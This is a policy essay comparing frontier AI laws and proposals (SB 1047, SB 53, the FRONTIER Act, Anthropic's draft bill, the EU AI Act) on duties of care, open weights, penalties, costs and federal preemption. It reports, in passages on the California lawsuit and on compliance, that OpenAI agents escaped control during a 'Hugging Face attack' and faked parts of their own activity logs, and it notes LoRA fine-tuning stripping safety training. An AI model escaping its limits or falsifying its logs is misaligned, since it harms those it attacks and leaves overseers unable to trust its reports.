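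**The shutdown capability** covered training and every copy of the model under the developer's control. The developer set out in its own protocol when it would use the capability, and it had to consider whether a sudden shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. The capability is useful only if somebody notices the problem. In its suit over the Hugging Face attack, the California Attorney General notes that OpenAI claims it didn't know it had lost control of its agents until Hugging Face told it days later.

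**Customer checks** applied to companies that rent out large computing clusters. If a customer wanted enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator had to record who the customer was, how it was paying and what it wanted the computers for, and assess whether it intended to train such a model. The operator had to keep records for seven years and be able to shut down the customer's computing. The checks would have caught a developer that ignored the law, but a customer could have avoided them by splitting its work among several providers. The threat to privacy was small, since hardly anyone rents computing on that scale.

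The first developer generally remained responsible for modified copies of a covered model. Someone who fine-tuned the model became the developer of the new version only if they spent more than $10 million and used at least 3 × 10^25 operations on the fine-tuning. If a startup spent $2 million adapting a covered model, the original developer still had to have taken reasonable care to prevent the adapted version from causing a critical harm.

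### What opponents said about it

Y Combinator claimed that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". The bill at the time required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, pointed out that perjury means knowingly making a false statement under oath, so an honest but wrong prediction would not qualify. Y Combinator's claim was therefore false even before the Legislature removed the perjury clause.

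Wiener was less accurate about civil liability. He wrote that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe then occurred. But the Legislature later amended the bill to stop the attorney general from seeking civil penalties when a violation had caused no harm and threatened none. Even the final text allowed penalties for an imminent threat to public safety and let the attorney general ask a court for an order against a developer before anyone was hurt.

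His better argument was that people could already sue any developer, large or small, whose model contributed to an injury. SB 1047 did not change those rights or give private plaintiffs new ones. This answered the claim that the bill would expose startups to lawsuits for the first time. It also implies that the bill's main contribution was the duties it placed on developers before they released a model, rather than the liability that opponents concentrated on.

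The National Venture Capital Association objected to a different standard in a letter of August 6 (NVCA, 2024). It said developers would have to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that a model had a hazardous capability, even after someone else had removed its safeguards. No developer could honestly promise that, but the bill as passed did not require it.

The more serious complaint about the final wording was that nobody knew what reasonable care meant for a frontier model. More than 200 people signed an *Open Letter* to Newsom in September 2024, and some added comments. In his, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, predicted that developers would copy one another to protect themselves, because trying a new approach to safety would risk "incurring huge future liability". He said the resulting "monoculture" would make AI less safe.

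Negligence law rewards copying less than Chilson suggested. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for lacking working radios that would have warned them of a storm, although few tugs carried radios at the time. A court can therefore find a whole industry careless. This answers the worry about monoculture but makes the uncertainty worse, because following normal industry practice does not guarantee protection from a lawsuit. Frontier developers also have no decided cases to guide them, whereas doctors, who face a similar standard, have thousands.

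### What the August amendments fixed

The amendments of August 2024 met several of these objections:

- Developers no longer certified compliance under penalty of perjury.
- "Reasonable care" replaced a duty to provide "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk, which critics had read as close to a guarantee.
- The attorney general could seek civil penalties from a developer only if a violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety.
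- The bill no longer created a Frontier Model Division, a new state agency to oversee developers.
- The $10 million minimum kept companies that did modest fine-tuning from becoming covered developers.

They did not satisfy people who opposed any duty before release or thought the law should punish only misuse. Developers also remained responsible for cheaply modified copies of their models, which was the main problem for open-weight models.

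### The open-weight objection

Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer cannot recall them, see what anyone does with them or stop anyone from changing them. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) describes removing the safety training from three sizes of Meta's model for less than $200 each, using a single graphics processor. The modified models then usually complied with harmful requests.

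Under SB 1047, such a copy would have remained the developer's responsibility if the original was large enough to be a covered model. Before releasing the weights, a developer would therefore have had to consider anything strangers might do to the model at low cost. It could have avoided that risk by keeping the weights private and offering the model through its own servers, where it could block dangerous users. Developers earn little directly from giving weights away, so they might have stopped over even a modest legal risk.

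Others would have borne most of the loss, including startups and universities that use open-weight models they could not afford to train. In his comment on the open letter, Siddhartha Jain, a researcher at Nvidia, described open-source developers as "reliant" on models that large organizations release. Joseph Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wrote that open models were essential for research on AI safety. Researchers generally need a model's weights to study what happens inside it.

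In his July letter, Wiener answered only part of this. He explained that the shutdown requirement did not apply to models outside the developer's control, as a recent amendment had made explicit. He also mentioned a new advisory council and a seat for the open-source community on an oversight board. But he did not discuss whether a developer would be liable for a copy that someone else had modified.

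Supporters of the bill could reply that reasonable care did not make a developer liable for every misuse. A court would have asked what the developer knew at the time of release, what it tested and what it could have done. Developers can take precautions before release. For example, O'Brien and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed text about biological threats from the training data of small models. The models still resisted learning the material after further training on 300 million tokens of it, although they could use dangerous information supplied in a prompt.

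SB 1047's threshold also meant that the bill would not have applied to any open-weight model available in the summer of 2024. The threshold was 10^26 operations, and the largest version of Llama 3.1, Meta's leading open-weight model at the time, used about 3.8 × 10^25.

But the objection was partly right about future models. If a model could help someone cause mass casualties, and any user could cheaply remove its safeguards, reasonable care might well have required the developer to keep its weights private. Supporters therefore cannot say that the bill would never have prevented an open release, but they can defend preventing one because an open release is irreversible, and exempting it would let a developer escape its duty by giving up control of the model.

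SB 53 and the laws modeled on it avoid the problem by regulating what the developer does. A company can publish its framework and transparency report, release the weights, and not be liable under the statute if someone else misuses them. It must still follow its own framework, but it can write one that suits open release. In the EU, developers of the largest open models still have to meet the safety duties, but under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally becomes responsible for its changes if making them takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

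The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary order a developer to take down a model's weights, but the order would not affect copies already on other people's computers. To stop an open-weight model effectively, the government would have to act before its release.

### The Senate's duty of care

The Senate draft would revive the central idea of SB 1047 at the federal level. *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) describes talks among Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar. Companies with the most advanced models would have to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. If the government blocked a model, the company could challenge the decision in federal court.

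When Reuters described the terms in September 2026, the senators had published no text and had not settled how much power the government would have. They also disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar said any agreement must make developers work with government experts to test their models.

A duty to design for a goal could be lighter or heavier than a duty of reasonable care. A sincere but poor effort could be enough if a company only has to show that it tried. If a court can decide that a better design was available, the duty resembles SB 1047's and is open to the same complaint about vagueness. The draft has one advantage over a liability rule alone, because tests by government experts could give companies and courts a clearer idea of what adequate care involves.

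### Stopping a model without a law written for it

A federal order has already led a developer to withdraw its best models. In June 2026, the Trump administration applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 amid concern about the models' hacking abilities. According to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, the White House ordered the company to suspend access for foreign users. Anthropic then suspended access for everyone to avoid the risk of violating the order.

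A company that sells access over the internet cannot easily tell which of its customers are foreign. American export rules can also treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. An order against foreign users therefore in practice applied to Americans too.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained that the administration had forced the shutdown "without any public explanation." It wanted Congress to protect AI-generated speech more firmly. Companies have few ways to contest such an order, because Congress exempted most decisions under the main export-control statute from the court review that usually applies to federal agencies.

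In the June episode, the executive branch found a power to block models in a trade law and used it without publishing a reason. People who oppose giving the government such a power often assume it would otherwise have none, which is hard to maintain after this episode. A statute that required a finding, set a time limit and provided for a hearing would have given Anthropic more protection. It might also be used more often, since officials would no longer have to stretch a law meant for something else.

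Anthropic had its own reasons to fear the executive branch. The Defense Department had designated it a supply chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of government work. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* reports that federal judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the designation on March 26.

### Anthropic's draft bill

In June, just before the export-control order, Anthropic published a policy framework in which it asked for stronger government powers. The Next Web covered the framework in *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, and Quartz (2026) quoted its call to "go beyond transparency to more serious and binding regulation". In October, *Politico* published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill included only a narrow power to block models.

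In *Anthropic to rewrite part of its leaked AI bill after safety backlash*, Stanciuc (2026) lists the conditions for an order. The risk had to be both foreseeable and imminent, meet the same casualty or damage threshold as in SB 53, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department could not issue the order itself and had to petition a federal court.

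According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Commerce would have to make its own detailed case in court to block a model, separate from anything an independent evaluator had found. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, users and the public.

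Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, American courts have interpreted statutes without deferring to agencies. They normally give more weight to an agency's technical judgments, but the draft would have ended that too. A judge with no background in AI would have had to decide afresh whether, for example, a model's performance on a hacking test showed that it could bring down a power grid.

The possible ways of stopping a model compare as follows.

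| Proposal or power | Who decides | What they must find | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | A court, if the attorney general sues | A violation of the bill | Ordinary court procedure |
| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk; a preliminary finding is enough at first | Provisional order lapses within 45 days; later orders last 90 |
| Senate draft | The federal government | That the model is unsafe; no detailed test published | Challenge in federal court |
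| Anthropic's draft | A court, if Commerce petitions | Foreseeable and imminent risk of a listed catastrophe | Court weighs the harm of blocking |
| Export controls in June 2026 | The executive branch | No finding made public | Little court review |

Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had also criticized OpenAI over SB 53, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He objected that it listed the harms of blocking a model but did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The draft would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk, so he thought it would probably make a dangerous model harder to block than it is under existing law.

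His complaint about the list is fair but a little overstated. A court would consider the list only after finding an imminent catastrophe, so it would already have the danger in mind. Still, a one-sided list makes it easier for the developer's lawyers to argue that lost sales and disrupted customers outweigh a danger that nobody can measure precisely. Congress could fix this by adding one clause.

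Hashim also criticized the draft as too rigid, because under it Commerce could never set standards for what counts as a safe model. But he thought its provisions on company security, containment failures and the automation of AI research were better than the FRONTIER Act's.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the court petition in a statement quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino called the power to halt a model "substantial", said it needed protection against abuse, and compared the procedure to how courts handle urgent workplace dangers. Cimino agreed that the standard must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power, and said it was probably time to reconsider the thresholds borrowed from California. Anthropic would also rewrite the clauses overriding state law to make clear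 that states could regulate a developer's ability to shut down its models.

Mowshowitz replied that workplace accidents are limited in scale, while losing control of a frontier model may be permanent. He argued that the government should therefore be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterward. He added that even workplace-safety law lets a court issue an order, lasting up to five days, before the employer can respond. The department would also depend heavily on an evaluator that the developer had chosen, so it might struggle to build a case quickly.

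Cimino said the draft would leave the government's export controls and other national security powers in place, but Stanciuc reports that it barred any other agency or official from suspending a model. If Cimino is right, the draft would have carefully limited the Commerce Department's new power but left the government free to repeat what it did in June.

Anthropic was right to want a judge involved, but going to a judge first may be too slow, as its critics said. The law could let the Secretary suspend a model for a week or two and require a court to approve anything longer. The court could defer to the department's technical findings at first and examine them more closely as time passed. The FRONTIER Act's provisional order is structured well, but 45 days is a long time for a company to lose its main product because of a preliminary determination.

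### Whether the penalties are too high or too low

NVCA called SB 1047's fines "excessively harsh". Critics of SB 53 make the opposite complaint, that a fine of $1 million means nothing to a large developer. Suppose a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue trains a model with $500 million worth of computing power, then breaks one rule for 30 days.

| Law or bill | Maximum for a first violation | For a repeat |
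|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | $50 million, only after harm or an imminent threat | $150 million |
| SB 53 | $1 million | $1 million |
| RAISE Act and SB 315 | $1 million | $3 million |
| FRONTIER Act | $30 million, at $1 million a day | Same daily rate |
| EU AI Act | $1.5 billion | Same limit |

The company would earn back SB 53's maximum fine in under 11 minutes of sales. If following its framework meant delaying a profitable release by even a day, paying the fine would be cheaper. A developer might break several rules at once, and it would lose some goodwill if officially found to have broken the law, but the state maximums are too low to deter a very large company that cares only about money. For a company with $500 million in revenue, just at SB 53's threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's sales, which is noticeable but still small.

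Low penalties make more sense when a law is new and its duties are vague. A company should not lose hundreds of millions of dollars because it misread an ambiguous sentence in its own framework. Legislators could prevent this and still deter large companies by tying the maximum fine to revenue, as the EU does, and reserving large fines for deliberate or repeated violations.

The damage from a catastrophe could exceed everything the company owns, so no fine would be large enough. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes making developers pay extra damages for smaller accidents that could easily have become catastrophes, and requiring them to carry insurance. The Hugging Face attack resembles the accidents Weil had in mind. No enacted frontier AI law includes either measure.

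### Whether existing law is enough

Some opponents of SB 1047 argued that a special law was unnecessary. One signatory of the open letter wrote that "our existing laws already cover malicious use of products". The California Attorney General partly agrees. The *California AG’s Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI* told companies that develop or use AI to comply with the state's general laws, including those against unfair and fraudulent business practices.

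California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack on November 16, 2026, under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The complaint alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous, ran them in a flawed test environment, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta wants OpenAI to change its risky practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI answered that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found, and pointed to the reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July.

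The suit supports the opponents' argument in one respect. State officials had concluded that SB 53 did not even require the attack to be reported, but California could still sue the developer under two much older laws. Penalties under those laws can also be higher. The unfair competition law allows up to $2,500 per violation, and a court may count every misleading communication as a separate violation. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in such penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants.

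California still has to win its case. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right the public shares, such as the right to safe streets or clean water. OpenAI could argue that its agents harmed only one company and a few others, and that a risk to critical infrastructure is not yet an interference with it. The deception claim depends on what OpenAI promised. A developer that had said nothing publicly about its safety testing would be harder to sue for deception, so companies can again benefit from saying less under this law.

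According to the National Law Review, Florida's suit against OpenAI claims strict product liability and seeks to hold Sam Altman personally liable. Under strict product liability, a company can be liable for a defective product even if it was careful. Courts have traditionally applied that rule to physical goods. If Florida wins, developers in that state will face a stricter standard than the reasonable care they fought in SB 1047.

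Existing law is also slow. Santa Clara County sued paint manufacturers in 2000, arguing that lead paint in old homes was a public nuisance, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019. A judge can order temporary changes much sooner, but California did not ask for any until four months after the attack. The attorney general's office is still building its expertise. Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* describes the office's plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists".

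General law can punish a developer and perhaps make it reform, but it did not require OpenAI to report the warning signs in May.

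## Cost, innovation and international competition

Opponents of frontier rules object to what even a careful developer would have to spend every year, in addition to fines and lawsuits when something goes wrong, and to what the whole country might lose as a result. In its letter about SB 1047, NVCA claimed that complying would be expensive, that startups would suffer most, and that the bill would undermine American leadership in AI. These claims need separate answers, because an expensive rule might trouble only very large companies, and a cheap one could still make a country lose its lead if it delayed an important model for long enough.

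### What compliance costs

The cost objection succeeds only if a law makes developers spend much more than they would have spent anyway. Few people have published estimates. The Future Society, a nonprofit that favored stricter rules, estimated the cost of complying with a draft of the EU law in its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, asked chatbots to estimate the hours that companies would need to comply with the Commerce Department's proposed reporting rule, in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025), and with the RAISE Act, in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025). The California Assembly Appropriations Committee (2025) looked at what the state would spend on SB 53, and the California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) looked at what it would spend on a proposed ballot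 measure to create an AI safety commission.

| Who made the estimate | Rule | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Future Society | European Parliament's 2023 draft of the AI Act | €0.8 million to €1.4 million per model | Five extra staff for three to five months at San Francisco salaries, plus outside testing and documentation |
| Commerce Department | 2024 reporting rule | 333 hours a year per company | 5,000 hours divided among 15 companies |
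| Rinehart | The same rule | 280 to 1,140 hours in the first year | Three chatbots |
| Rinehart | RAISE Act as drafted in June 2025 | 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year, then 280 to 1,600 | Several chatbots |
| California Assembly Appropriations Committee | SB 53 as drafted in July 2025 | $1.1 million, then $2 million a year, for the state's Department of Justice | Eight staff and outside consultants |
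| California Legislative Analyst's Office | Proposed safety commission | Tens of millions of dollars a year, mostly from fees and penalties on developers | A new agency with technical experts |

None of these figures measures the cost of a law in force. The Future Society's draft never became law, and its main estimate, that compliance would take 0.07% to 1.34% of the investment in a model, is probably too low because it counts the full price of chips and other hardware, which a developer can reuse, as part of that investment. If all the hardware for the largest model in the analysis were used for four such models, the share would rise from 0.07% to about 0.26%, which is still very small.

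Rinehart called his own estimates "heroic", and a chatbot is no special source of information on how long a legal department takes to do this work. He is right that official estimates are unreliable too, citing a 2018 review by Congress's audit office that found one federal paperwork estimate too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours. But even his highest figure for the RAISE Act, 2,810 hours, is less than a year's work for two people, and the draft he tested was stricter than the law Governor Hochul signed.

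Much of this work would happen without a law. SB 53's sponsors told legislators that its requirements were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing", according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025). How much companies were doing varied, however. CSIS cites Oxford researchers who found that developers' published frameworks closely matched the EU Code, but also a 2025 index in which only three of seven companies reported substantial testing for dangers such as bioterrorism. A developer that had skipped such tests would face a new expense if it started them. In a letter reproduced by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), Anthropic argued that without SB 53, competition could push developers to cut back their safety programs. If so, the law protects companies that already pay for safety work against competitors that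 avoid the expense.

### Twenty staff, and what they leave out

A company with $500 million in revenue, the threshold for a large developer under SB 53, would spend $8 million a year, or 1.6% of revenue, on twenty compliance staff at $400,000 each. A company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.016% on the same team. Twenty people work about 40,000 hours a year, 14 times Rinehart's highest estimate for the RAISE Act, so the example favors the objection by assuming a high cost.

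However, it leaves out delay, which can cost far more than staff. If the smaller company expects a new model to bring in $100 million a year, each month of delay costs it about $8.3 million, slightly more than the whole team costs. If the larger company expects $10 billion a year from its model, a month of delay costs about $830 million. Unlike staff costs, the cost of delay does not shrink as a share of revenue when a company grows.

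SB 53 has no waiting period, so it delays a release only if the developer hasn't finished its documents or hasn't yet done something it promised in its framework to do before release. A duty to prove that a model is safe enough could take much longer to satisfy. The cost objection is therefore much stronger against SB 1047's duty of care, or the FRONTIER Act's review of whether safeguards are adequate, than against a requirement to publish documents.

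Legal risk is harder to price. A 10% chance of paying SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million adds only $100,000 to a company's expected costs. Even after the Legislature cut the maximum from $10 million, business groups called it excessive for a paperwork error and asked for 60 days to correct violations. A company may also fear that its reports will help someone sue it, and may pay lawyers to examine every sentence.

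Compliance takes staff time as well as money. A safety researcher who writes reports for regulators has less time for research. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) call such losses opportunity costs and note that they can exceed the direct costs over time. O'Keefe and Frazier, legal scholars who usually disagree about how much to regulate AI, propose that some rules take effect only when AI can do most of the compliance work cheaply. AI systems could run safety tests, draft transparency reports and watch for incidents.

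Using AI to write compliance reports would suit a rule with heavy paperwork better than SB 53, which already costs little to follow. It also raises a problem peculiar to the AI industry, where the model under review could be writing its own safety report. Such a report would need careful human checking, because OpenAI's agents faked parts of their own activity logs during the Hugging Face attack.

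### Large firms and small ones

Much of the cost of compliance is the same whatever a company's size, so it takes a larger share of revenue at smaller companies. Employing twenty compliance staff, for example, would take 16% of revenue at a company that earned $50 million. O'Keefe and Frazier cite a working paper that found the EU's GDPR drove about a third of the apps out of Google's app store.

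This is a good objection to frontier laws only if small companies also bear the cost. The GDPR applies to almost any business that handles Europeans' personal data, while the thresholds in frontier laws exempt most startups. A smaller company that trained a model above SB 53's threshold would have only the lighter duties, which do not require a team of twenty.

A law can still hurt small companies through their suppliers. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) warned that the bill would deter small businesses from using open-source models to compete with larger companies. CCIA's *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025) predicted that the RAISE Act, as the legislature had passed it, would force many open projects to close or leave New York. Both warnings depended on the bills holding the original developer responsible for what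 others did with its model, which neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act as signed does.

Business groups also criticized SB 53 for sparing small developers. The California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet wrote jointly that the bill should focus on "model risk, not developer size", and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer with a powerful model. Their point about risk is reasonable, but a legislature that follows their advice will have to impose some costs on small companies.

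### The European dispute

The EU provides a longer test of these objections than any American state because its duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. According to CSIS, those duties also cover more models and more kinds of risk than any US state law.

On July 3, 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, BNP Paribas and the AI developer Mistral, asked the European Commission to pause the AI Act's main duties for two years. They said unclear and overlapping rules were making Europe less competitive. The Commission refused the next day and published the Code of Practice on July 10.

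Meta announced on July 18 that it would not sign the Code. It said the Code created legal uncertainty, went far beyond the Act, and would hold back frontier models in Europe and the companies that build on them. Meta was partly right about the scope, since the Code goes further than the Act on outside evaluation. Meta must still show by other means that it complies with the Act (METR, 2026). That could easily cost more than following the Code, because Meta has to persuade the Commission that its own approach is good enough.

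xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It objected to other parts of the Code, especially on copyright, as harmful to innovation. Its partial signature is therefore poor evidence that frontier safety duties cost too much, since those were the duties it accepted. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the whole Code, and so did Mistral, a week or so after asking for a pause. Google said as it signed that the rules could still slow AI development in Europe.

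The Commission later gave way on other parts of the Act, proposing a simplification package in November 2025 that has since become law. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, now start in December 2027 instead of August 2026, and rules for AI built into regulated products start in August 2028, a year later than planned. The duties on general-purpose models kept their timetable, so the companies that had asked for a pause got much of what they wanted as users of AI, but frontier developers got very little.

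On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce those duties. Its AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models and order corrections. It can also restrict a model's access to the European market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The office sent its first formal requests to developers on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

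A request for information is much less severe than a fine or a ban. Such a small unit is unlikely to delay many releases, but it may also miss a lot. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post.

### Whether developers left or held back models

Companies have kept AI products out of Europe, but the best-known cases involved laws other than frontier safety rules. Google launched its Bard chatbot in the EU in July 2023, almost four months after the US, because Ireland's data-protection regulator had raised questions. Apple delayed several AI features in 2024 and blamed an EU competition law. Meta withheld its multimodal Llama models, which work with images as well as text, in the summer of 2024, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. It was then in a dispute with European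 privacy regulators over training on its users' posts. These cases show that regulation can keep products from customers, but not that frontier safety duties have done so, because those duties did not yet apply.

Those duties also cannot explain why Europe has so few frontier developers. In December 2023, before the AI Act became law, The Future Society counted six companies with models trained using more than 10^24 operations. Five were American and one, Baidu, was Chinese.

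*Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills* (2024), an Encina Advisors study hosted on the California Chamber's website, concluded that "substantial portions" of California's AI industry would close or leave under SB 1047. Encina didn't estimate the size of the loss because it said the industry was too new. The study listed 111,259 jobs in one "AI-related industry", but that category covers research in engineering and the physical and life sciences generally. Encina also warned that startups couldn't tell which expenses counted toward the bill's $100 million threshold. The final bill counted only the cost of computing power.

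Newsom vetoed SB 1047, so nobody can test the prediction. SB 53 is a weaker test because it requires less, but there is no well-documented case of a developer leaving California or withholding a model because of it. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex a month after the law took effect. Leaving the state would also achieve little. Senator Wiener pointed out in 2024 that SB 1047 would apply to any developer doing business in California, wherever it was based, and few developers would give up the state's customers to avoid publishing a framework.

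A much heavier law might change that calculation. The proposed safety commission could delay increases in a model's capabilities, charge companies up to 0.5% of their California revenue each year, and fine them up to 20% of that revenue for some violations. Even then, the Legislative Analyst's Office said it was uncertain whether companies would change where they invest.

An export-control order in June 2026 led Anthropic to suspend Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone. This remains the clearest case of an American government taking a frontier model off the market, and it did not involve a frontier safety law.

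### Competition with China

CSIS describes winning the AI race, particularly against China, as the focus of the Trump administration's AI policy, which treats burdensome regulation as an obstacle. Applied to frontier laws, the argument is roughly this:

1. The country with the best AI will gain a large military and economic advantage.
2. America's lead over China is short.
3. American rules slow American developers but not Chinese ones.
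4. The delay is long enough to use up much of the lead.

The American lead over China is short. Epoch AI estimated at the start of 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023, and the best Chinese models are still some months behind. California would also struggle to collect a fine from a company based in China.

China also regulates its own developers. O'Keefe and Frazier note that it has "hardly taken a laissez-faire attitude" toward them. Since 2023, a Chinese company has generally had to pass a security assessment and register its model before offering a chatbot to the public. No American state requires similar permission.

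The argument is weakest at its last step, at least as an objection to disclosure requirements. SB 53 lets a developer train a model without asking or telling anyone, and use it internally as soon as it is ready. Writing a report takes staff time but almost no computing power, which is much scarcer. Even if the paperwork delayed a public release by two weeks, the company's researchers could keep working on the next model.

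Some duties may even protect the US lead in AI. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they guard unreleased model weights. A rival that stole those weights would catch up at once, so if the rule led one company to improve its security, the benefit to the United States could outweigh the time spent writing the description.

NVCA made a different argument about foreign competition, warning that restricting California's developers could leave people more exposed to dangerous models from elsewhere because local companies would be less able to build defenses. Anthropic's early release of Mythos Preview to defenders shows that strong models can help with defense. The argument counts against stopping a developer from building such a model, but not against requiring the developer to publish its test results.

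The race with China is a much more serious objection to the FRONTIER Act's emergency power. A 45-day provisional order followed by one 90-day final order would last 135 days, almost two-thirds of a seven-month lead, though other American developers could keep working. The Commerce Secretary could reduce the damage by suspending only the model's release, so that the developer could keep studying and improving it.

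## State or federal rules

Many industry groups and the Trump administration want Congress, rather than the states, to write any rules for frontier developers. They argue that differing state laws are costly to follow, that one state should not govern companies' conduct in others, and that only the federal government has the expertise and classified information needed to judge whether a model is dangerous. The objection about cost may come even from a developer that could easily afford to comply with a single disclosure law.

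### Where the three state laws differ

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors rely on the first of these arguments. They want uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state regulations, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

State laws can differ without conflicting, but the laws in *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959) did conflict. Illinois required curved mudguards on trucks and Arkansas required straight ones, so a driver could not obey both states without changing the mudguards on the way. The Supreme Court struck down the Illinois rule.

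The California, New York and Illinois frontier laws have no obvious pair of duties like that. Their main differences are these:

| Matter | California | New York | Illinois | How to obey all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours in the enrolled text, though some summaries give 15 days | Report within 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly from 2028 | Hire one auditor |
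| Register of owners | No | Filing every two years | No | File in New York |
| Agency power to add detailed rules | Very limited | Some | None stated | Follow New York's rules |
| Largest fine, first violation and repeat | $1 million, $1 million | $1 million, $3 million | $1 million, $3 million | Fines can add up |

A company can obey all three laws by following the strictest version of each duty, though it will have extra forms to file and more officials to deal with. If breaking one promise in its framework violated all three laws, it could owe a total of $3 million for a first violation and $7 million for a repeat.

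Identical wording can also cause trouble if officials interpret it differently. California concluded that the Hugging Face attack was not a critical safety incident. From January 2027, New York could apply almost the same definition to a similar attack and conclude that it was one. The company could protect itself by reporting to both states, which would take very little effort.

The patchwork argument is stronger as a prediction. CSIS lists Michigan and Massachusetts among the states with frontier bills, and Michigan's bill would cover a different set of companies because its thresholds are based on spending. If thirty states each chose their own thresholds, forms and audit standards, even a large developer would have reason to complain. But so far the states' rules have become more alike. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the California, New York and Michigan bills shared several features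 before a governor had signed any of them, and Hochul then brought New York's law closer to California's.

### Matching laws as a national standard

OpenAI has argued that matching state laws can partly substitute for a federal one. When Hochul signed the RAISE Act, Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, said OpenAI still preferred a single federal standard but welcomed New York's decision to align with California. OpenAI later endorsed the Illinois bill, even though the bill added audits.

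George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center gives two reasons to think state rules could set a national standard. California, New York and Illinois have very large economies, and many of the companies building frontier models will probably comply with the strictest common standard. Because the frameworks are public, a developer has no reason to write a less careful one for Ohio than for Illinois.

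The arrangement lasts only as long as the states keep copying one another. Since the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI and others have asked California to change its incident rules. If California does so and the other states don't follow, developers will have to meet California's version, and the strictest state will in effect set the rule for the country. Voters in Texas would have no say. That matters little when the rule requires a company to publish a document, which burdens Texans very little and may help them, but it would matter much more if one state could delay a model's release, because the other states would probably have to wait too.

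Matching laws therefore resolve most of the patchwork objection to disclosure rules. But a state would still lack access to federal secrets, and three attorneys general could still sue over the same mistake.

### One state governing conduct in another

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. Courts have long held that this also limits what states can do when Congress has passed no law on the subject. This limit, called the dormant commerce clause, is mainly meant to stop states from favoring their own businesses over out-of-state competitors. Companies have also used it to argue that a state may not control business outside its borders or burden interstate trade too heavily for too little local benefit.

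The Supreme Court narrowed the argument against state laws that affect conduct outside the state's borders in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens. The state imports nearly all its pork, so farmers elsewhere bore most of the cost of larger pens. The pork producers admitted that the law treated Californian and out-of-state farmers alike, but said it was invalid because of its effects in other states. All nine justices rejected the idea that such effects almost automatically make a law unconstitutional, recognizing that many state laws affect behavior elsewhere.

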